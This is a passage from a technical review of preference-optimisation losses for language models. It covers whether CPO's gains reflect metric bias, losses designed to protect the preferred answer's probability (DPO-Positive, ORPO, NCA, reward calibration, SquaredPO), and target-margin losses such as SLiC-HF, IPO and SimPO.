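Xu and colleagues used KIWI-XXL and XCOMET both to select the preferred translations and to evaluate the trained models. CPO may therefore have taught the model to produce whatever scores well on these metrics, including features that don't make a translation better. Xu and colleagues raised this objection themselves and answered it in several ways.

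They first rebuilt the training pairs with only one of the metrics. For translation from English, pairs chosen with XCOMET alone raised the KIWI-XXL score from 82.66 to 85.43, nearly as much as pairs chosen with KIWI-XXL (85.87). They also scored the original CPO model with BLEURT, a neural metric from another family that compares a translation with a reference. The BLEURT score rose from 75.02 to 76.04 from English and from 73.96 to 74.79 into English.

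This rules out a quirk of one metric but not a bias that several share. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when developers use the same or related metrics to build and evaluate a system. It examined two other uses of metrics, filtering training data and choosing among candidate translations. It found that scores for individual translations were strongly distorted, even on metrics that nobody had directly optimised. KIWI-XXL and XCOMET are closely related, so swapping one for the other provides only weak evidence. BLEURT provides somewhat better evidence because it is less closely related.

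Xu and colleagues' second reply is that DPO and fine-tuning used the same metric-chosen pairs but failed to raise scores for translation from English. If bias alone could raise a score, they argue, it should have done so for those methods too, so CPO's gains are unlikely to come from bias alone. This argument is weak, because a method that learns more effectively from the pairs will pick up more of both the real quality and the metric bias in them. CPO could therefore have learned the bias even though DPO did not.

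CPO's results were worse on BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with the reference. For translation from English, CPO lowered the BLEU score from 31.87 to 27.03, whereas fine-tuning and DPO lowered it by only about one point. For translation into English, the score hardly changed. Xu and colleagues regard BLEU as outdated for strong systems, since a good translation can use different words from the reference. They cite a competition-winning system for Czech to English. Its BLEU score of 64.14 was about 20 points above those of most other systems, but the metrics that don't use a reference ranked it below GPT-4.

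Their criticism of BLEU is fair, but the fall is large by the standard they applied to the other metrics. In the same estimates, a BLEU difference of 3.35 corresponds to 85% agreement with people, so a drop of 4.84 would predict that people prefer the original model. The rise in KIWI-XXL predicts the opposite, with more than 90% agreement. However, the estimates come from comparisons that did not involve a system trained on a metric's choices.

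Part of the fall comes from the data. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, reran CPO with Xu and colleagues' code and settings. They chose the pairs with XCOMET and also measured CometKiwi, their name for KIWI-XXL, and chrF, which counts shared character sequences. These are their results from English:

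| Training | XCOMET | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA-13B-LoRA) | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| Fine-tuning | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 |
| CPO | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| CPO, no human references among the candidates | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |

Removing the human references from the candidates made chrF rise instead of fall and cut the gain on CometKiwi by two thirds. Pairs that include a human reference therefore produced both the largest metric gains and the fall in chrF. These results don't establish whether such pairs taught the model to avoid real flaws in human translations or harmless features that lower the metric scores.

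Agrawal and colleagues noticed another side effect when they trained TowerInstruct-7B on Xu and colleagues' pairs. The model's translations became significantly longer, probably because the preferred translations in that dataset, many of them by GPT-4, were longer on average than the rejected ones.

Human ratings answer the objection most directly. Xu and colleagues sampled 400 sentences from the Chinese-to-English test set and had four bilingual speakers rate 100 each, from 0 to 6, without knowing which model had written which translation. The average rating rose from 4.86 for the starting model to 5.16 after CPO. The CPO translation was rated better for 37.5% of the sentences and worse for 22.2%, and the rest were ties. A difference of that size over 400 sentences is unlikely to be chance, so the Chinese-to-English translations did improve.

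But the raters did not see translations from the fine-tuned or DPO models, and fine-tuning alone achieved 59% of CPO's gain on KIWI-XXL from Chinese to English. The ratings therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from CPO's loss and how much from better training examples.

Independent human ratings gave weaker support to the claim that ALMA-13B-R matches GPT-4. Agrawal and colleagues had one professional linguist per language pair rate five systems' translations of 200 WMT 2023 sentences from 0 to 100. From English to German, ALMA-13B-R scored 84.96 and GPT-4 scored 87.98, and none of the differences between systems was significant. From Chinese to English, ALMA-13B-R scored 66.02 and GPT-4 scored 79.12, a significant difference, although the linguist marked up to a quarter of the Chinese source sentences as problematic.

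The same ratings show that the training labels were noisy. The combination of metrics that Xu and colleagues had used picked a translation that the linguist also placed first in only 45.5% of cases for German and 46.6% for Chinese.

A safer design selects translations with one metric, then evaluates them with several other metrics and human raters, as *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) does. For CPO, the most informative human ratings would cover translations from English, where the metrics show its largest advantage, and compare it with both fine-tuning and DPO plus a likelihood term. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Agrawal and colleagues collected such ratings.

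## Other ways to protect the preferred answer

CPO's likelihood term raises the preferred answer's probability on every pair, even if that answer has lost none. If the term is too strong, it also raises the rejected answer's probability. In the earlier gradient example, both answers move in the intended directions only if the weight ratio $d_w/d_l$ is between 1.25 and 1.8, and the gap between them narrows if the ratio is above 4. Other losses are designed to stay within the usable range, either by applying the protection only when the preferred answer has lost probability or by adjusting the ratio during training.

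### A penalty below the reference probability

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty to DPO that is zero while the preferred answer is at least as probable as under the reference model. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, the loss is

$$-\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l-\lambda\max\{0,\;\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\}\big)\Big]$$

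where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are DPO's implicit rewards. Above the reference probability, the weight ratio is 1, as in DPO. Below it, the ratio is $1+\lambda/\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, the usable range in the example corresponds to a $\lambda$ between 0.025 and 0.08. With $\lambda=0.05$, both answers move in the intended directions. With $\lambda=0.1$, both rise, and above 0.3 the gap narrows.

Setting $\lambda$ too high does less harm here than in CPO, because the penalty disappears once the preferred answer recovers to its reference probability. With small enough steps, the preferred answer in the example would stay near that probability while the rejected answer's probability kept falling.

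But the penalty is inside the logistic function, so a large fall in the rejected answer's log-probability can still outweigh it. In the invented pair, the preferred answer's log-probability drops by 5. At $\lambda=0.1$, the penalty reduces the reward gap from 1.7 to 1.2, and the loss still falls from 0.693 to 0.263. The loss would rise only if $\lambda$ were above 0.34.

In Yuan and colleagues' runs on Reddit summaries, DPO-Positive consistently raised the preferred answers' log-probability. They tracked only probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether the summaries improved.

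### A penalty on the reference model's own answer

The abbreviation DPOP can mean either DPO-Positive or an unrelated loss from 2026. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, uses it for DPO with a penalty on a third answer, $y_g$. This is the reference model's greedy answer, which the model writes by choosing the most probable token at every step. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,w\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{pen}}(y_g),\qquad w=\max\{0,\;\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\}$$

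The weight $w$, which training treats as a constant, is positive only while the model ranks the pair wrongly. The most successful penalty was

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{pen}}(y_g)=-\frac{2}{\beta_p}\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta_p}{|y_g|}\log\pi_\theta(y_g\mid x)-\gamma_p\right)$$

which falls as the greedy answer becomes less likely. The constants $\beta_p$ and $\gamma_p$ set its steepness and its threshold.

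Such a penalty could help if the preferred answer would otherwise lose probability to the greedy answer. It could hurt if the two answers are similar, since lowering the greedy answer's probability would then lower the preferred answer's too. The weight depends on total log-probabilities, so the penalty will often apply simply because the preferred answer is longer.

Sun reports these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where AlphaDPO is a loss whose target margin varies from pair to pair:

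| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO | Greedy-answer penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 41.8% | 44.0% | 41.5% | 46.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 66.9% | 73.1% | 74.9% | 78.2% |

This is evidence of better output, but Sun does not report the probabilities of the preferred answers. The results depended heavily on the form of the penalty. Llama scored 41.4% when each token of the greedy answer was penalised directly, slightly below its score with plain DPO.

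Sun also ranked the settings by their scores on AlpacaEval 2, the same benchmark used in the final comparison, which favours the new loss. With Llama, the fifth-best setting scored 43.5%, below SimPO. The Gemma result is more convincing because the five best settings all scored at least 76.8%, above every baseline.

### Fine-tuning with an odds ratio

*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) combines fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage. Its loss, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), needs neither a reference model nor a fine-tuned starting model.

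Their motivation was a small experiment on the effect of too much protection. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, an early language model, on only the preferred answers in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The rejected answers also became more likely, sometimes more likely than the preferred ones. Because this training doesn't push down the rejected answer, $d_l$ is zero and the ratio is infinite. In the gradient example, the rejected answer would gain 5 units of log-probability for every 4 that the preferred answer gained.

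ORPO therefore adds a contrastive term to the fine-tuning loss. Let $p$ be the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, $p=\exp\big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)$. Its odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\mathbb E\left[\log p_w+\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)\right]$$

As *RainbowPO* (2024) notes, ORPO resembles CPO in that it has a likelihood term and no reference model, but ORPO also normalises for length. Using odds makes little difference for most answers, because it only multiplies the contrastive gradient for an answer of probability $p$ by $1/(1-p)$, which is 1.11 at $p=0.1$. This factor grows as an answer becomes more probable, although Hong and colleagues at one point describe it as larger for improbable answers.

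Differentiating the loss gives the weight ratio

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l}=\frac{|y_l|}{|y_w|}\cdot\frac{1+\lambda\delta/(1-p_w)}{\lambda\delta/(1-p_l)}$$

where $\delta$ is close to 1 when the odds favour the rejected answer and close to 0 when they favour the preferred one. For the invented pair before training, the ratio is about 16 at $\lambda=0.1$, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral, and about 7 at their value for Phi-2, 0.25. ORPO is therefore mostly fine-tuning. That is deliberate, because they argue that a minor penalty on the rejected answers is enough. But with gradients like those in the example, such a ratio would raise both answers and narrow the gap.

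The results concern output. On AlpacaEval 2, without length correction, the win rates were:

| Base model | Comparison | ORPO |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 0.8% with SFT and DPO | 6.4% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 5.0% for Meta's chat version | 9.4% |
| Mistral (7B) | 11.0% for Zephyr-β, trained with DPO | 11.3%, or 12.2% with cleaned data |

Only the Phi-2 row compares ORPO with a DPO model that Hong and colleagues trained. Their DPO run on Llama-2 produced answers they could not evaluate. The Mistral scores have standard errors of about one point, so they don't establish a lead over Zephyr. ORPO produced usable chat models in one stage, but these comparisons don't show that the odds ratio was responsible.

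### Matching the weights to the gradients

A fixed ratio suits some pairs and not others, so Yuan and colleagues suggest computing it from the gradients. Their normalised preference optimisation divides each gradient by its own length, which changes DPO's step to

$$\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\left(\frac{g_w}{\|g_w\|}-\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}\right)$$

To first order, the preferred answer's log-probability now changes in proportion to $\|g_w\|(1-\cos)$ and the rejected answer's in proportion to $-\|g_l\|(1-\cos)$, where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so neither can move in the wrong direction. The weight ratio is $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, which is 1.5 in the example. When the gradients are nearly parallel, both log-probabilities hardly change. At a cosine of 0.95, they change at one twentieth of the speed they would with perpendicular gradients.

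Yuan and colleagues also outline sparse preference optimisation, which would learn to compare only the words that distinguish the two answers. This would directly address the pushes on words the answers share. They present both methods as potential designs and report no output scores for either.

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns the same target ratio into a procedure that works with many losses. It calls the usable range of ratios the disentanglement band. On a logarithmic scale, the band's centre is $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, the ratio that normalised preference optimisation uses. The procedure aims for the centre because that leaves the most room for random fluctuations in either direction.

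Their method, reward calibration, multiplies the push on the preferred answer by $s$ and divides the push on the rejected answer by $s$, with

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|}{d_w/d_l}}$$

Calibration changes the gradient of the loss but not its value. For DPO in the example, $s$ is 1.22, which strengthens the push on the preferred answer. For CPO with a summed likelihood term, which starts at a ratio of 19 on the invented pair, $s$ is 0.28, so calibration would cut the push on the preferred answer by more than two thirds and make the push on the rejected answer 3.6 times as strong.

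In practice, Chen, Wu and colleagues estimate the gradient lengths from the model's last trainable layer and smooth the ratios over many training steps. As a result, the method adds only about 0.4 hours to an 11-hour Mistral run. But training then corrects an average imbalance, so individual pairs can still fall outside their own bands.

On Pythia-2.8B, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers often both fell under DPO and tended to rise together under CPO. With calibration, the preferred answer's probability more often held steady or rose while the rejected answer's fell.

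The effect on output was much less consistent. The next table gives average scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics after training on UltraFeedback.

| Model and loss | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| Mistral-7B, CPO | 35.9 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 44.8 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimPO | 45.5 | 45.8 |
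| Qwen2.5-7B, CPO | 45.3 | 45.3 |

The one large gain is hard to trust because an evaluation error may account for part of it. Without calibration, the Mistral model trained with DPO scored close to chance on two multiple-choice tests, with 11.7 on MMLU-Pro and 22.7 on ARC, but a normal 37.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its scores on MMLU-Pro, ARC and a third test, BBH, match those of a collapsed model in the same table to two decimal places, even though the collapsed model solved no GSM8K problems.

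The Pythia-2.8B results are better evidence because calibration improved both the probabilities and the output. It raised DPO's ARC score from 34.0 to 37.1, and the calibrated model won 70.6% of comparisons with its uncalibrated counterpart on AlpacaEval 2. For the stronger models, better-behaved probabilities made almost no difference to the scores. The conference version, *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, accordingly claims better performance only in "several settings" in its abstract.

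### Weakening the push on the rejected answer

*ACPO*, the study of models for images and text, proposes a loss that changes only the rejected answer's weight. Asymmetric constrained preference optimisation uses

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{ACPO}}=-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat\alpha\,\hat r_l),\qquad \hat\alpha=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\hat r_w-\delta(|y_w|+|y_l|)}{\hat r_l},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Training treats $\hat\alpha$ as a constant, so the weight ratio is $1/\hat\alpha$. The term $\delta(|y_w|+|y_l|)$ is a target margin that grows with the length of the answers. If the rejected answer's reward is negative, $\hat\alpha$ stays at 1 until the reward gap exceeds the target, then shrinks. The experiments used $\delta=0.1$ and kept $\hat\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.95, which limits the ratio to between 1.05 and 3.3.

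This protection starts late. For the invented pair, the reward gap after training is 1.7, well below the target margin of 4.5, so the ratio is still 1.05 even though the preferred answer has already lost probability. Early in training, $\hat\alpha$ also drops to its minimum if the rejected answer becomes more likely than under the reference model while the preferred answer's reward is still below the target. ACPO then weakens the push on the rejected answer even though that answer has just gained probability.

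In the reported runs, ACPO nevertheless ended with much more probable preferred answers. Their average implicit reward was about +10, compared with +2 for DPO, while rejected answers averaged about −20 with ACPO and −25 with DPO. Because DPO's reward for preferred answers was still positive, their decline after the first 1,000 steps had reversed only part of their earlier gain. ACPO therefore improved on a DPO run that had no net displacement of preferred answers.

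The final reward gap was about 30. With $\delta=0.1$, a gap of 30 meets the target only if the two answers total fewer than about 300 tokens. For longer pairs, ACPO would have stayed close to DPO throughout.

ACPO also improved the models' output. On POPE, which tests whether a model's answers include objects that are not in an image, the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3 model scored 88.5 before preference training, 86.9 after DPO and 89.2 after ACPO. The corresponding scores for the 8-billion-parameter version were 88.8, 86.9 and 89.3. On MM-IFEval, a test of instruction-following, the larger model's score rose from 0.48 to 0.50 with DPO and to 0.57 with ACPO.

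There is evidence at two model sizes that ACPO both raises the preferred answer's probability and improves the output. However, the 320,000 training pairs are not public, and every DPO-based loss in the comparison used $\beta=0.1$. With a different $\beta$, DPO might have lost less on POPE.

### Replacing the KL divergence

DPO's loss follows from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective, so a different penalty leads to a different loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* studies penalties of the form

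$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f(t_y),\qquad t_y=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is the case $f(t)=t\log t$. In general, the implicit reward in the DPO loss becomes $\beta f'(t)$, where $f'$ is the derivative of $f$. The work sets two conditions on $f$:

- As $t$ approaches zero, $f'(t)$ must approach minus infinity. The optimal model then gives every answer some probability, so the step from the optimum to a preference loss remains valid. Earlier work had also required $f$ to be convex, which turns out to be unnecessary.
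- The minimum of $f$ must lie at $t=1$ or above. Otherwise the loss favours displacement.

The second condition comes from a weakness in the data. A preference dataset contains only a few answers per prompt, and the same loss follows from an objective that penalises changes to the probabilities of those answers alone. If some answer outside the data is at least as good, keeping probability on the answers in the data improves that objective only by reducing the penalty. With the KL function, the penalty is smallest at $t=1/e$, where an answer has about 37% of its reference probability. The optimum therefore leaves each answer in the data, including the preferred one, with at most that share.

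The proposed loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, whose minimum is at 1. Its implicit reward is

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\,\frac{\log t}{t}$$

The paper interprets this as DPO with a $\beta$ that grows when an answer loses probability, which should counteract a fall in the preferred answer's probability. But $\beta$ also grows for the rejected answer, whose probability usually falls further. Suppose the rejected answer's log-probability drops by 5 and $\beta$ is 0.01, the value in the experiments. Its implicit reward is then −7.4, compared with −0.05 under DPO. If the preferred answer's probability has not changed, the loss is already below 0.001, and training on that pair has practically stopped. SquaredPO may therefore limit displacement mainly by stopping training on each pair early.

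The formula also creates a problem for answers that gain probability. The function $(\log t)/t$ peaks at $t=e\approx 2.7$, so once an answer is more than 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model, the loss pushes its probability down if it is preferred and up if it is rejected. The two conditions don't rule this out, and the paper proves that the second is necessary to avoid displacement but doesn't prove that it is sufficient.

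In the main experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on Reddit summaries for four epochs. Preferred answers still lost probability with SquaredPO, but less than with DPO. Of the preferred answers whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing probability in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The next table shows how often the trained models' summaries beat the starting model's. It includes χPO, a related loss whose $f$ has its minimum at 0.57.

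| Epochs of training | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage that long training did to DPO, but its summaries were never clearly better than the starting model's. After one epoch, the usual length of preference training, DPO did slightly better on summarisation and AlpacaEval 2, but the differences were too small to matter. The experiments used standard DPO settings, so tuning might help SquaredPO. There is evidence that SquaredPO reduces the fall in the preferred answer's probability and protects against overtraining, but not yet that it improves output in normal use.

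### A separate goal for each answer

Pointwise losses avoid the ambiguity of a reward gap by fixing what should happen to each answer. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, derive one from a guessing game. Someone draws an answer from either the reference model or the ideal model, and a classifier has to tell which. If the classifier's estimate is $\sigma(\hat r)$, its accuracy depends on the absolute level of each implicit reward. For a preference pair, the resulting loss, noise contrastive alignment (NCA), is

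$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NCA}}=-\log\sigma(\hat r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_l)$$

The first term pushes the preferred answer up, and the other two push both answers down. These effects on the preferred answer cancel out at $\hat r_w=\log2$. At $\beta=0.1$, the preferred answer is then 1,024 ($2^{10}$) times as likely as under the reference model.

For the invented pair, NCA assigns different losses to the two outcomes that DPO rates equally. The loss is 1.26 for the model that made the preferred answer less likely and 1.09 for the one that made it more likely. However, the loss before training is 1.39, so the first model still counts as an improvement.

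The weight ratio starts at 1, as in DPO, so the preferred answer's probability can fall at first. By the end of the invented example, the ratio has risen to 8.7, which would bring that probability back up. With the example's gradients, the rejected answer's probability would rise too.

Chen, He and colleagues found that NCA prevented the fall in preferred answers' likelihood seen with DPO. They also report that NCA significantly outperformed DPO in mathematics and coding. The evidence that protecting the preferred answer helps is weaker for general chat. With four rated answers per prompt, NCA beat DPO in 59.4% of direct comparisons, but InfoNCA, a related method, also beat DPO in 56.9%. InfoNCA depends only on relative rewards and has the same falling likelihoods as DPO, so most of NCA's gain probably came from the extra answers.

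Other pointwise losses show that separate goals for the preferred and rejected answers help but don't guarantee good behaviour. Yuan and colleagues tested self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), whose squared loss gives the preferred answer a high target and the rejected answer a low one. On the Reddit summaries, SPPO raised the preferred answer's probability and lowered the rejected answer's. In Chen, Wu and colleagues' experiments, a pointwise loss called DIL-BCE stayed near the centre of the disentanglement band. Its average score for Mistral-7B was 36.39, almost identical to SimPO's 36.36. DDRO, another pointwise loss, left the band on Pythia-2.8B and was also used to train the collapsed Mistral model.

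*Cal-DPO* (2024) likewise aims to calibrate the individual implicit rewards in DPO. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) makes the intended direction a choice that depends on the data. Its APO-zero loss pushes preferred answers up and rejected ones down, and suits data whose preferred answers are better than what the model already writes. If the model is already better than those answers, the work recommends APO-down:

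$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{APO\text{-}down}}=\sigma(\hat r_w)-\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)$$

The first term lowers the preferred answer's probability, and the second lowers the rejected answer's probability even more, which widens the gap between them. The two terms are designed to produce likelihood displacement.

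## Fixed target margins and length normalisation

A preferred answer can stay probable and still rank below the rejected one. A target margin addresses this by building a required reward gap into the loss. The best-known losses with a fixed target margin differ once a pair reaches it: SLiC-HF stops widening the gap, IPO narrows it if it overshoots, and SimPO keeps widening it with less and less force. SimPO also divides each answer's log-probability by its length, and much of its advantage over DPO comes from this length normalisation.

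### SLiC-HF: a threshold

Sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback (SLiC-HF) is a hinge loss with a likelihood term. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, developed it for summarising Reddit posts. With $\delta_\theta$ as the model's log-probability gap and $\gamma$ as the target margin, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SLiC\text{-}HF}}=\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\;\gamma-\delta_\theta)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)\big]$$

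Here $y_s$ is a summary that the model should remain likely to write, either a human one from the fine-tuning data or the best of the model's own attempts. Later comparisons, including SimPO's, use the preferred answer as $y_s$. Zhao and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1, so once the preferred summary is about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one, the hinge term is zero and only the likelihood term affects training on that pair.

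Zhao and colleagues trained T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, in two ways. The direct version used 64,000 human comparisons of summaries by other models. Its loss fell as expected, but its summaries kept getting longer without levelling off. At the best checkpoint they averaged 41 words, compared with 24 before preference training and 27 for the human-written summaries. The other version sampled eight summaries per post from the model itself and used an 11-billion-parameter ranking model to choose the pairs. It converged reliably, at about 38 words. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the direct version's summary length did not stabilise because its training summaries came from other models.

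Crowd workers picked the SLiC-HF summary as the best of four for 73 of 100 posts. In a separate comparison with a much larger model trained with RLHF, they preferred SLiC-HF 66% of the time. However, the SLiC-HF summaries were about 12% longer, and the two models performed similarly once Zhao and colleagues controlled for length.

### IPO: an exact target

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets a finite goal because DPO's rewards can grow without bound. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from an objective that covers both DPO and RLHF:

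$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The model writes $y$, a fixed distribution $\mu$ supplies the competing answer $y'$, and $\tau$ plays the role of DPO's $\beta$. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO and RLHF correspond to $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. This function rises steeply near certainty, so raising an answer's support $q$ from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to $\Psi$, slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%. At 100% support, $\Psi$ is infinite, and the optimal model never writes the losing answer, however large $\tau$ is.

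Most pairs in ordinary datasets have only one label, so support for the preferred response appears unanimous. RLHF has less trouble with this in practice because developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits such extreme preferences.

IPO replaces $\Psi$ with the identity function, so the benefit of winning can never exceed 1. The optimal model then satisfies a simple equation: the growth of the log-probability gap over the reference equals the difference between the two answers' average win rates, divided by $\tau$. To fit this equation to labelled pairs, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues count each pair in both orders, with a target of $1/\tau$ in one order and zero in the other. Averaging the two squared errors gives, up to a constant,

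$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb E\left[\left(\delta_\theta-\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and everyone prefers the first. The optimal DPO policy always generates the first answer. The optimal IPO policy generates it 62% of the time at $\tau=1$ and 99.3% of the time at $\tau=0.1$, so $\tau$ still controls how far the policy moves from the reference model.

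Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference on toy problems with three or four possible answers and no language model. When one answer won all its comparisons, DPO moved all the probability to it at every $\tau$, while IPO stayed close to the reference when $\tau$ was large. The advantage did not carry over to chat models in Meng and colleagues' experiments, where IPO's length-controlled win rate was 3 to 7 points below DPO's in all four main setups.

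### SimPO: a soft floor under the average

Meng and colleagues began from a mismatch between training and use. DPO's implicit reward compares the model with its reference, but the reference plays no part when the model writes an answer. As their count of correctly ranked training pairs showed, a higher DPO reward often does not mean a higher probability. They therefore took as the reward the quantity that they consider closest to what guides generation, the average log-probability per token:

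$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

They then added a target margin to the Bradley-Terry model, which becomes $p(y_w\succ y_l)=\sigma(r_w-r_l-\gamma)$. Statisticians use the same constant to represent home advantage in sport. Here the rejected answer has the advantage, and the preferred one must overcome a head start of $\gamma$. With $a_w$ and $a_l$ as the average log-probabilities of the two answers, maximising the likelihood of the labels gives

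$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(a_w-a_l)-\gamma\big)\big]$$

The logistic function makes $\gamma$ a soft requirement, because the factor that scales the gradient shrinks as the reward gap grows but never reaches zero. This factor is 0.5 when the gap equals $\gamma$, 0.27 when the gap exceeds $\gamma$ by 1, and 0.05 when the gap exceeds $\gamma$ by 3.

In an invented example, training lowers the log-probability of a 20-token preferred answer from −40 to −45 and that of a 25-token rejected answer from −38 to −60. The losses treat this change differently.

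| Loss | Goal | Loss before | Loss after | Effect beyond the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF, hinge only ($\gamma=1$) | Log-probability gap of at least 1 | 3 | 0 | No push |
| IPO ($\tau=0.1$) | Gap exactly 5 above the reference's | 25 | 144 | Push in the opposite direction |
| SimPO ($\beta=2$, $\gamma=1$) | Reward gap of at least 1 | 2.09 | 1.10 | Weaker push |

Under SLiC-HF, the pair's hinge loss is now zero, so it contributes no further gradient through that term. Under IPO, the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses has grown by 17, which is 12 more than the target. Under SimPO, the average log-probability per token has moved from −2.00 to −2.25 for the preferred response and from −1.52 to −2.40 for the rejected one. With β = 2, the reward gap is only 0.3, which is still below the target margin.

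IPO's loss depends only on the gap, so displacement does not cause the rise. A model that widened the gap by 17 while making the preferred answer *more* likely would also have a loss of 144.

IPO's result also depends on the implementation. Yuan and colleagues note that Hugging Face's TRL library averages IPO's log-probabilities over tokens, a change that IPO's developers later recommended. On this scale the gap has grown by only 0.63. With the target still at 5, the loss falls from 25 to 19, and training continues to widen the gap. A value of $\tau$ chosen for total log-probabilities therefore has a quite different effect in the averaged version.

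### Why a constant margin cannot prevent displacement

Adding a target margin to DPO gives the loss

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\delta_\theta-\delta_{\mathrm{ref}})-\gamma\big)$$

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ again be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. Since $\gamma$ is a constant, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\ell=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\gamma-\beta(\delta_\theta-\delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\,(g_w-g_l)$$

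The margin appears only in the positive factor $\sigma(\cdot)$, so the step has the same direction as in DPO, $g_w-g_l$. In the first-order formula for gradient entanglement, whether the preferred answer becomes more or less likely still depends on the sign of $\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$, which does not contain $\gamma$. If a DPO step lowers the preferred answer's probability, the same step with a margin therefore lowers it too.

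A margin can even speed up the decline in a preferred answer's probability. At the end of training on the invented pair, the reward gap under DPO is 1.7 and the factor is 0.154. With $\gamma=3$ the factor would be 0.786, so any such decline would be about five times as fast.

The argument extends to any loss that depends only on the log-probability gap. For SLiC-HF's hinge loss, the factor is 1 below the margin and 0 above it. For IPO, the factor becomes negative beyond the target, which reverses both pushes. A low target can therefore limit displacement by ending the push early, or undo some of it, but it cannot make a harmful step towards the target beneficial.

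This applies to one pair at a time, but across a dataset a margin also changes how much each pair counts relative to the others. Under DPO, the factor for a pair with a reward gap of 0 is 28 times that for a pair with a gap of 4. With $\gamma=3$, it is only 3.5 times as large. The margin thus gives more relative weight to pairs that the model already ranks well, which can change the direction of the combined step. This may help or hurt the preferred answers, depending on the data.

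### What length normalisation changes

Dividing by length does change the direction of a step. For SimPO it is

$$\frac{g_w}{|y_w|}-\frac{g_l}{|y_l|}$$

so the weight ratio $d_w/d_l$ is $|y_l|/|y_w|$, whatever the margin. The invented pair's ratio of 1.25 is exactly the lower end of the usable range in the earlier gradient example. The preferred answer's probability then holds steady to first order while the rejected answer's falls. If the lengths were the other way round, the ratio would be 0.8 and the preferred answer would become less likely.

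SimPO's loss can therefore differ between two outcomes that have the same DPO loss. It is 1.10 for the model that made the preferred answer 148 times less likely and 0.97 for the model that made it 148 times more likely. If the lengths of the two answers were swapped, the first model would have the lower loss.

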